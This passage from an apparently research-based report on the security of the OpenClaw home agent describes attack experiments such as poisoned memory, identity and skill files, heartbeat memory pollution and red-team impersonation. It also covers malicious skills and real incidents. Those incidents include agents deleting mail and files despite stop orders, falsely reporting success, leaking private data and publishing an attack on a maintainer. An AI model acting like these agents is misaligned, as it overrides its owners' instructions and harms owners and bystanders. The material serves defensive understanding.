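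Operators may have little time to update before attackers act. On 1 February, two days after the fixed version came out, depthfirst published its report with demonstration code. An operator who installed OpenClaw in January and never updated it would have missed all the fixes below. The last column lists steps still worth taking after a late update. The advice to replace the token after the first flaw comes from depthfirst, and the other steps follow from how each flaw worked.

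| Flaw | First fixed version | What to do besides updating |
|---|---|---|
| Token sent to an address in a link (CVE-2026-25253) | 2026.1.29 | Replace the gateway token and check the approval and sandbox settings |
| Password guessing from a web page (ClawJacked) | 2026.2.25 | Replace the password and remove unknown devices and scheduled jobs |
| Token and password in the browser address | 2026.3.7 | Replace both and clear the browser history |
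| Gaps in the settings guard | 2026.4.20 and 2026.4.23 | Compare the settings with an older copy |

Automatic updates would shorten the delay, but they have their own risks. In the months before version 2.0, OpenClaw published a new version about every two days. Some releases change how existing jobs work, as the August release did with heartbeats, and an automatic update could easily make such a change while the operator is asleep.

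An attacker could also tamper with the update itself. OX Security warns that one malicious change, or one developer's stolen account, could put a backdoor on hundreds of thousands of machines. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recommends turning off automatic downloads from npm, the public registry that distributes OpenClaw, and reviewing every package before installing it. A household that runs an agent to keep track of school emails doesn't have staff to do this, as a university might.

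For most homes, a sensible compromise is to install security fixes within a day or two and wait a week or so for other releases, so that other people have time to notice a broken or malicious one. The operator should back up the settings and state folder before each update. The agent can check the project's advisories every morning and message her about new fixes, but she should install updates herself, because an agent with permission to replace its own software could be tricked into installing something else.

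## Controlled experiments on attacks and defences

OpenClaw may not count it as a flaw when a planted email leads the agent to misuse one of its own tools, so the project's advisories give little idea of how often this happens. In 2026, several research teams tried to find out by attacking agents they had set up themselves. They usually measured the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the harmful action.

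### A Mac mini with altered files

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested the agent OpenClaw in conditions close to those of a home installation. They ran it on a Mac mini, gave it access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, and messaged it through Telegram. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved, and every email went to an address the researchers controlled.

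The agent's persistent state can be divided into three parts. Knowledge is what the agent has noted about its owner and her habits, which OpenClaw keeps in MEMORY.md. On a family's machine, an attacker might add a false note there that the owner always pays a certain invoice without checking it. Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its owner and its working rules. The attacker might list his own address in these files as the owner's backup mailbox. Capability is the folder of skills, including their scripts. The attacker might hide a destructive command in a weather skill.

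The researchers wrote twelve scenarios. Six involve leaking private data, such as login keys, a passport scan or medical notes. The other six involve actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers, permanently deleting mail or ending a contract in the owner's name. The researchers tested each scenario with unaltered files, then again after altering one part of the persistent state, usually making the harmful request in a new session. This gave 88 cases per model, each run five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking first.

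| State of the files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Altered knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Altered identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Altered capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over the four models, the success rate rose from 24.6 per cent to between 64 and 74 per cent, depending on which part was altered. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but even its lowest rate with altered files was more than three times its rate with unaltered files. In the runs without tampering (first row), the agents still carried out a risky request without asking in 6 to 22 of 60 attempts.

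The agents seldom refused to save a false fact. Opus 4.6 saved 75 per cent of the planted notes to MEMORY.md, and the other three models saved at least 98 per cent. With a false note already in the file, the agents took the harmful action in 80 to 100 per cent of runs. Opus did so in 80 per cent of runs when the false claim was in the memory file, and in 40 per cent when it appeared only in the current conversation. For GPT-5.4, the two rates were almost the same.

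Results were most uneven for malicious skills. When the harmful instruction was in a skill's written description, Opus followed it in only 3.3 per cent of runs. When similar harm was in a script bundled with the skill, Opus ran the script every time, because an agent can start a script without the model reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused to run it, which lowered its rate to 77.1 per cent. A better model therefore helps against harmful text but does little against code it doesn't read.

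These rates show what happens once an attacker has got a message through to the agent or a skill onto the disk. The researchers planted the false notes with their own prompts, and the skill tests began with the malicious skill already on the machine. The experiment doesn't show how often a stranger's email to a family mailbox would get that far.

### Why a restart brings the change back

These changes remain after the gateway restarts. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads the memory files, identity files and skill descriptions into the context. A false note in memory therefore reappears as one of the agent's own notes, usually with no label showing who wrote it.

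Starting a new conversation removes a false claim that was only in the old one. If the attack changed a file, the operator has to find and delete the altered part or restore a copy from before the attack, which requires knowing roughly when the attack happened.

### What the agent reads in the background

An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent with ordinary false claims, without planting an instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such claims could enter an agent's memory during heartbeat runs, when the agent reads messages and websites on a timer. In the version tested, from 24 January 2026, the heartbeat ran in the agent's main conversation, so anything the agent read during a run was still in the context when the owner next asked a question, even if she had never seen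 it.

The team built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, and planted nine false claims on it. Three recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted fictional investment services with a hidden weakness, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. Five agents read the posts. All used the model Claude Haiku 4.5, but each was set to a different personality, such as Bold, Cheerful or Skeptical.

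In the first experiment, the researchers asked a related question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the Bold agent gave a misled answer in 61.1 per cent of runs and the Skeptical agent in 16.7 per cent. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the poster's rank. This favours attackers, who can open several accounts more easily than they can become moderators.

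Letting the agents search the web made little difference at this stage. The Skeptical agent's rate fell to 11.1 per cent, but the Bold agent's stayed the same. An agent could leave the search tool unused, or search and still trust the post.

The next two experiments tested whether the claims lasted. After the heartbeat, the researchers gave the agent some unrelated tasks and then asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. They then started a new session and asked the related question. In one version the agent had read a single false post, and in the other the false post was one of twenty in a growing feed.

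| What the user asked the agent to save | Single post: saved | Single post: misled later | One post in twenty: saved | One post in twenty: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting (a casual hint) | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
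| Useful findings, naming MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The "misled later" figures are for agents without web search. With web search, the figures in the last row fall from 75.6 to 42.2 per cent for the single post, and from 17.8 to 11.1 per cent for the mixed feed.

An inbox or a parents' group chat is more like the mixed feed, so the right-hand columns are the better guide for a home. Their figures are rough, though, because they appear to come from only 45 runs per row. At that sample size, the drop from 17.8 to 13.3 per cent when the request became firmer is a difference of two runs and is probably due to chance.

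The row of zeros means that the agents saved nothing false when nobody asked them to save anything. This is limited reassurance because OpenClaw, depending on its settings, can prompt the model to save notes before it condenses a long conversation. A service that runs for weeks will reach that point by itself, and this experiment didn't test that case.

The operator's agent might read a message at night that wrongly says the class trip has moved to Friday. If the operator tells it the next evening to remember everything important, it can save the wrong date in its notes. A week later, it may give her that date as fact. If it had looked up the trip at her request, it would more likely have named the message it relied on, and she could have judged the source.

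OpenClaw has since changed how it handles heartbeats. Among other changes, it now removes turns with nothing to report from the transcript. The standard check in the late 2026 version still uses the main conversation, so the same route is probably open, but these rates were measured on the January version. Zhang and colleagues suggest running heartbeats in a separate context and recording the source of each saved note, but they did not test either measure.

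### Six agents and twenty testers

Testing with a fixed list of attacks can reveal only the weaknesses its writers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers instead spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents however they chose. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, with email, a Discord chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted shell access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

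Several agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. A tester who was not the owner claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another agent refused when a tester asked for a social security number in its owner's email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The babysitter in the earlier example could easily use the second wording by accident.

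One agent did serious damage while trying to keep a secret. A tester told it the secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so after asking her to confirm, it reset its entire local mail set-up. It reported success, but the message was still in the owner's mailbox at the mail company, and he had to reinstall the mail software.

In another case, a tester changed his Discord display name to the owner's. The agent noticed that the account number behind the name did not match and refused his requests. He then opened a new private chat under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, it deleted its memory and settings files and gave him administrative access.

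Some failures would be hard to notice on an unattended machine. A tester asked an agent to watch a file, and the agent started two background scripts that had no stopping condition. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each stopped a mail server from working. A tester told two agents to respond to each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That is less than OpenClaw's own estimate for a single heartbeat with a full history. The endless scripts are the more serious problem because they keep running after the conversation ends.

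One lasting change would be hard to find even with a good backup. A tester persuaded an agent to write a set of rules with him in an online document, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory. He later added rules of his own. When he reminded the agent to check the rules, it tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the chat server. The link in the memory file never changed, so comparing that file with a recent copy would not have revealed the added rules.

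The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused instructions in encoded text and in a picture, and they dismissed more than 14 variations of false administrator commands. However, clumsy attacks are a poor test of whether an agent is safe. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites another team's test with a similar pattern, in which models that were highly resistant to a single planted message gave way in 95.5 per cent of cases to attacks that left a backdoor in the agent's workspace over several steps.

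The cases in Shapira and colleagues' study show only that such failures can happen, since the study did not try to estimate failure rates. The agents' free use of the shell matches OpenClaw's default, but they dealt with many people by design, whereas a home gateway normally makes strangers pair before it processes their messages. The study also provides little evidence about runs that a timer starts, because scheduled tasks often failed to run in the February versions and people set off most of what the agents did.

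### Six frameworks, different models

Zheng and colleagues also cite a comparison of six agent frameworks (the software around the model) as evidence that all six are seriously vulnerable. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, running 205 test cases in 13 categories on OpenClaw and five products based on it. The cases follow the stages of a break-in, from exploring the machine to stealing data and damaging files.

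The overall success rate was lowest for MaxClaw, a cloud service from MiniMax, at 16.0 per cent, and highest for QClaw, Tencent's version for the owner's own computer, at 54.9 per cent. It was 19.4 per cent for OpenClaw, 29.6 per cent for ArkClaw, 40.8 per cent for KimiClaw and 49.5 per cent for AutoClaw.

This ranking is a poor basis for choosing a product because the frameworks did not use the same model. OpenClaw's figure comes from GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V. A low rate can also mean that an agent was not capable enough to carry out the attacks, rather than that it refused them. The researchers observed that MaxClaw performed relatively weakly on complex break-ins with several stages.

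The researchers ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw. In tests that involved moving from one computer to others on the network, it succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 66.7 per cent in KimiClaw. The difference probably comes from the tools and freedom that each framework gives the model. The percentages are consistent with only a dozen such tests in each framework, with one success in OpenClaw and eight in KimiClaw, but that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

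The attacks counted as successes also vary in seriousness. Success rates were highest, above 65 per cent on average, for exploring the machine and its network. An operator would want the agent to run many of the same commands when the Wi-Fi is down. They also help an intruder, but listing network connections does no harm in itself, and including such cases raises the overall success rate.

### Defences and their costs

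Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three ways of making the agent more careful, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that was easiest to attack once its files had been altered. They added facts about risk to the memory file, such as that refunds are irreversible. They added rules to the identity files, such as one requiring the agent to confirm before acting on outside services. They also installed a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with real consequences.

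| Defence | Unaltered files | Altered knowledge | Altered identity | Altered capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in the identity files | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist skill, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |
| Checklist skill, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |

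The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent did not open it even before sensitive actions, and attacks still succeeded at high rates. An operator who installs a security skill and sees it in the list could easily believe it is protecting her. No version of the checklist did much against malicious scripts, because it has no effect on a script that is already running.

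The results probably overstate how well these defences work. The facts in the memory file covered the harms in all twelve scenarios, including passport scans and cancelled subscriptions, and the checklist warned against the kind of reassuring wording that some of the attacks used. A family's real risks would match such notes less closely. The researchers also report no tests of attacks rewritten to get around the defences, which a determined attacker would try.

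They also did not measure whether these three defences reduced the agent's useful work. Any question to the owner counted as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score, even though it would be of little use at night, when the owner is asleep.

The researchers did measure how a stricter rule affected legitimate changes as well as malicious ones. The rule told the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. On average, the share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87 to 5 per cent. The share of legitimate changes that did so, such as adding a new contact's details, fell from 100 per cent to 13.2 per cent or less, depending on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, the share was slightly higher for malicious changes than for legitimate ones.

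Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably tell the two kinds of change apart, and that protecting the files therefore stops the agent from learning. The figures support the first claim, but the second seems too strong for a home with an attentive operator, because the rule makes the agent ask and she can say yes. The test appears to have counted only whether the agent wrote the change, with nobody there to answer. For an attentive operator, much of the lost function would be a delay, which would last until morning if the agent asked at 2 a.m. The rule does not address skills.

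The other studies tested weaker measures in passing. In the heartbeat experiments, the Skeptical personality cut misled answers to about a quarter of the Bold agent's rate, but the researchers did not measure whether it made the agent less helpful. They fixed the false posts in advance and acknowledge that an attacker who adapted posts to the agent could do better. KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, yet the overall attack success rate against the product was still 40.8 per cent. Wang, Gao and colleagues doubt that such filters can stop attacks in disguised wording.

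Newer defences rely less on the model's judgement. *ZoneClaw* (2026) divides the agent's work into roles, each with its own context and list of permitted tools, which makes it harder for outside text to reach the memory that guides the agent's actions. It needs no change to OpenClaw's code. The paper compares it with four other approaches, including a monitor that checks what the agent writes to its files and a guard that checks each action as the agent takes it.

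### Whether the success rates have fallen

Two papers from October 2026 are relevant here, but neither is conclusive. The main experiments in *ZoneClaw* use Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the Sonnet in the Mac mini study, with 15 trials for each of eight combinations. They also use different scenarios, so a lower rate in these experiments could simply mean that the attacks were weaker.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) retests three of the four models from the Mac mini study, with 30 cases for each kind of file. Attacks on OpenClaw's memory file succeeded in 70.0 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4, 63.3 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 53.3 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the April study, the same three models had accepted at least 98 per cent of the planted notes. Better models cannot explain the lower rates, because the models are the same. The test cases differ, and the version of OpenClaw may differ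 too.

The fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was not in the earlier study and had the highest rate for every kind of OpenClaw file, up to 86.7 per cent. Choosing a different model can therefore make an agent easier to attack. During the attacks on the memory file, OpenClaw still scored 87 to 90 per cent on its legitimate tasks, depending on the model, so an operator could get good results from an agent whose memory already contained false notes.

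*AutoRedClaw* also tests Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. With Sonnet 4.5, attacks on its file of standing instructions succeeded in 43.3 per cent of cases, compared with 70.0 per cent for the similar file in OpenClaw. Like the comparison of OpenClaw and KimiClaw, this suggests that the software around the model affects how often attacks succeed.

The chance of harm in a home depends on how often attacks arrive as well as how often they succeed, so even an accurate success rate is not enough to estimate it. Suppose the operator's agent reads 50 emails a day, or 18,250 a year, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. If each such attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 60 per cent. A defence that halves the success rate lowers this chance to about 37 per cent, and one that cuts the success rate to 5 per cent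 lowers it to about 9 per cent.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and none of these experiments measures the real figure. The real figure matters as much as the success rate, because halving either has the same effect. Running the agent less often would help less against attacks than against random mistakes, because one morning run reads the same emails that 48 runs would have read during the day.

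## Incident reports from real deployments

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the attacks and counted how often they worked. Reports from people's own machines rarely include such counts, but they do describe failures that nobody planned. In the best-known case, an agent on a Mac mini deleted its owner's mail with no attacker involved.

### Deleted mail and deleted files

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, after OpenClaw had handled a small practice inbox well for weeks, she let it work on her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed.

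The real inbox was much larger, and its contents filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing the older part with a short summary. According to Yue, her instruction to wait was lost in the process, which left the agent with only the task of clearing the inbox.

Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. Over the next three minutes, she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent ran commands to move every email from before 15 February to the trash, except those on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue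 on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

It is less clear why her messages failed, and only the gateway's logs could show the cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions commenters who pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". None of the messages in her screenshot was that word alone, so the gateway may have treated them as ordinary text for the model. They may also have waited in the queue, since each session handles one request at a time.

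The screenshot shows the commands and Yue's attempts to stop them. The explanation that compaction dropped her instruction is her own, but it is consistent with how compaction works. The agent wrote in its apology that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is poor evidence that the instruction was still in the context when the agent ran the commands, because Yue had just put it back there by repeating it in her question.

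The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The agent's apology mentions "hundreds" of emails, Tom's Hardware refers to the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete Yue's mail. The visible commands moved mail to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps it for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered much of it.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. The practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so longer testing on it would not have revealed this fault. She was awake and watching her phone, but if the same job had run at 3 a.m., the agent would probably have finished it.

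Two later cases show how little time even an attentive owner may have to intervene. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* described how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and it correctly detected the danger. The test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the directory's location and deleted the directory. Guillemot interrupted it too late, but recovered most of his data from version histories and logs.

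In the other case, an agent was rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 links to a developer's working files. It followed the links and deleted about 48,000 of the files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The article relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Both agents were coding assistants doing tasks their users had assigned, so neither case is direct evidence about always-on services. But by default, OpenClaw's agent can run the same kinds of command under the operator's account, with nobody there to interrupt it.

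### Messages the owner did not expect

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The Daily Star's shorter version says all 500 went to random contacts. Boyd blamed poorly assembled software. From his account alone, it is unclear whether the model issued a command for each message or a programming fault repeated them.

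A blogger at Boxmining woke to find that his agent had messaged his girlfriend on WhatsApp. He had recently moved to Discord and thought he had disconnected WhatsApp, but overnight the agent tried to restore the connection. Each message from his girlfriend then triggered a pairing request. He says the agent messaged her "completely on its own", but OpenClaw normally replies to unknown senders with a pairing code, so the gateway probably sent the replies without using the model. The remedy is to remove the old channel properly, and a better model would not have helped.

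### The dating profile

In February 2026, the news agency AFP reported on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents look for partners for their owners. A 21-year-old student in California named Luo discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him and was screening potential dates. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) quotes him as saying he was looking for love, but the profile didn't show who he really was.

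The Taipei Times version of AFP's report (2026) adds that Luo had told the agent to join Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, "and other platforms". He had not asked for a dating profile, but the instruction was broad enough to include one, so the claim that the agent acted without his direction is only partly right. An employee with the same instruction would probably have asked before joining a dating site, but the agent had no rule requiring it to.

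AFP also found that one popular profile used a model's photographs without her consent. This harmed someone who had no part in the experiment, but the finding doesn't establish whether an agent or a person chose the pictures. The site's rankings don't indicate wide use either, since a profile with nine matches ranked third among the "most wanted".

*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes another incident, from August, in which an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. "Hacked" could mean that the agent broke through a login or that it used a function the gym had left open. If the function was open, the gym's software would be partly at fault. Either way, the person removed had never agreed to deal with an agent.

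### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because an AI had evidently written it. Willison reported on 12 February that the account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media quotes the post's charge that he was "gatekeeping".

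These events are well documented because the proposed change, the rejection and the reply were public. It is harder to establish who decided to write the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was very probably running the account, but its operator could still have instructed it at any point.

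The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to this statement, the agent was an OpenClaw installation told to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had it create its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for replies. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

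The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack people. OpenClaw's default version of this file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so either the operator or the agent may have written them.

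Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He was the target of the attack and made these estimates without logs from the agent's machine. The operator's statement is the main evidence about the agent's instructions, and its writer had good reason to play down any personal involvement. It is also realistic that a human was posing as the agent. Shambaugh cites an estimate that humans posing as agents produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

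The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had produced them and withdrew the article.

The operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, a precaution that many home users skip. This kept the operator's personal data out of the agent's reach, but it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent published the attack through accounts it was supposed to use. The agent kept running for six days afterwards.

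### How malicious skills steal credentials

The theft cases are different because somebody intended the harm. ClawHub is a public registry where people publish and download skills for OpenClaw. Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on it around the start of February and classified 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

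A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a useful tool, such as a YouTube video summarizer, and came with professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", the documentation listed another program to install first. On Windows, this program could record keystrokes and came in a password-protected archive, so that antivirus software couldn't scan it. On a Mac, the user had to copy a disguised command into the terminal. The command downloaded a program that Koi identified as Atomic macOS Stealer.

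Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects Mac keychain passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines. If the operator pastes the command herself, the theft can succeed without any mistake by the language model. It also works on a machine whose gateway is not visible from the internet.

Six skills worked differently. Three offered a fake login tool. Two contained a working search function for a betting site, with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone used the search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of secret keys to an outside address. Of the 341 skills, it was the only one that Koi describes as directly targeting OpenClaw's own credentials. Most of the campaign used OpenClaw's popularity to spread malware that would have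 worked just as well on a computer without an agent.

### Reconciling the counts

By 16 February, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills from 341 to 824. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the malicious share had fallen from 11.9 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. Koi had already reported the first 341 for removal, so 824 is probably a running total, and the malicious share of skills still available for download that day may have been lower.

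Other companies obtained different figures. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports a count by the Chinese security company Antiy. In November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis.

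| Date in 2026 | Researcher | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857, the whole registry | 11.9% |
| Early February | Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | – | Those it analysed | About 17% |
| 5 February | Antiy, in VPN Central | 1,184 packages | – | – |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | More than 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| November (published) | Acronis, in Help Net Security | More than 575 | – | – |

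For the share of malicious skills in the whole ClawHub registry in February, Koi's 8 to 12 per cent is better supported than the popular claim of "over 800" skills, or "about 20 per cent". The two numbers in that claim don't match in Koi's data, because 824 is 20 per cent of only about 4,100 skills. The 20 per cent figure is closest to Bitdefender's 17 per cent, which describes the skills Bitdefender analysed, not necessarily all of ClawHub.

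Adding the counts together would also be wrong, because Trend Micro says the malicious skills it found overlap heavily with Koi's 341. Antiy's total may include packages that ClawHub had already removed, or several packages for one skill, but this is a guess, and VPN Central's report of the total is second-hand.

None of these figures measures how many people lost data. Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677, so a high count can reflect one criminal using a script to upload packages. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could then publish on ClawHub. The 12 per cent figure isn't the risk of installing a well-known skill, and an operator who mistypes a name may face a higher risk. Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names imitated that of ClawHub's command-line tool.

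Trend Micro found that malicious code removed from ClawHub remained in the site's GitHub repository and on other skill sites. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new discoveries, including two programs that stole passwords from Macs. Koi and Bitdefender (*Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*) both offer tools that check skills for such code, so they benefit from public concern, though Koi also published the names of the skills it had flagged so that others could check its work. Operators have to be careful with security scanners too, because Koi's February update reported fake ones among the malicious skills.

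### Ordinary malware and agent files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. It can arrive in a skill or by other means. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such thefts, reported that an infostealer had taken a victim's OpenClaw files.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware that stole an OpenClaw agent's files was probably a variant of Vidar, which has circulated since 2018, years before OpenClaw existed. It searched for file types and folders that often contain secrets, and the agent's files matched, although the malware had no special feature for agents. The stolen files included `openclaw.json`, which contained the gateway's token, and `device.json`, which contained cryptographic keys.

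A single infection is little evidence of how often infostealers take AI agents' files, though Hudson Rock presents the case as a milestone, the beginning of the theft of agents' "souls". In one respect the evidence is more worrying than that description, because if a general search is enough to collect an agent's files, earlier infostealer victims who ran OpenClaw may have lost theirs without anyone looking for them.

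Criminals have since begun to target AI credentials deliberately. In *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, Coker (2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec that new versions of the Aoki infostealer take keys and tokens for several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. An operator may keep these assistants on the same machine as a home gateway and pay for both through the same account.

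### Lost money and surprise bills

*Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) describes a warning from Anthropic that criminals were using stolen login sessions to use Claude on other people's accounts. This theft can look like a runaway agent because both appear as unexplained usage. An operator can tell them apart by comparing the model company's usage records with the runs on her own gateway. If the account was in use while the gateway was off, somebody else was using it.

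The evidence that unattended agents run up bills by themselves is weaker than the evidence for thefts. Under the defaults of July 2026, heartbeats with a full history could use 4.8 million tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost $14.40 a day, or $432 over 30 days, even if the agent found nothing to report. Checks in a fresh session would cost at most about $22 over the same period. Discounts for text that the model company has recently processed would lower the $432 considerably. These figures are calculations of possible costs and don't come from anyone's actual bill.

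Futurism's *Safety Last* reports a much larger loss claimed by a researcher on OpenAI's Codex team, who said he lost $450,000 in cryptocurrency. He had given an OpenClaw agent its own X account and wallet, and it sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. The figure comes from him, and the quoted value of a little-traded token can be far more than anyone would pay for it. If the account is accurate, the stranger needed no malware or stolen password, because the agent could spend the money and anyone could write to it. OpenClaw's security guidance warns about this combination.

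### Why the reports give no failure rate

An incident report can prove that a failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many failures occurred and how many agents were running, and neither number is available.

People rarely publish an account of an agent that sorted their mail correctly for six months, so the reports make failure look more common than it is. But some failures are also missing from the reports, because owners may be too embarrassed to report a mistake or may never notice it. Infostealers are designed to leave no obvious trace, and a stolen token can work for months while the agent keeps running normally.

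The press also favors incidents that make good stories. Yue's case became famous partly because of her job, and the same accident in an accountant's mailbox might have been reported only on a support forum. Many articles about her case rely on the same few posts, so having many of them adds little evidence. The AI Incident Database makes such cases easier to find, but a record based on the owner's account is no more reliable than that account.

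The number of agents in use is just as unclear, because neither GitHub stars nor internet scans measure it. The figures in the following example are invented, but none is obviously absurd. Suppose people reported ten serious accidents in a year. If 500,000 agents were active and every accident was reported, the annual rate would be one accident per 50,000 agents. If 50,000 agents were active and only one accident in a hundred was reported, the rate would be one per 50 agents, which is 1,000 times higher.

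The same uncertainty prevents a comparison between products. Nearly all the always-on agents in these reports ran OpenClaw, which also gets the most public attention.

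## Separating the agent from the rest of the home

Nobody knows how often home agents fail, so operators can't weigh an agent's usefulness against a measured risk. They can still decide in advance what the agent could reach if it were hijacked, meaning that it followed an attacker's instructions. Most published advice is about this decision, although some of it first covers whether people should run such an agent at all.

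### Whether to run one

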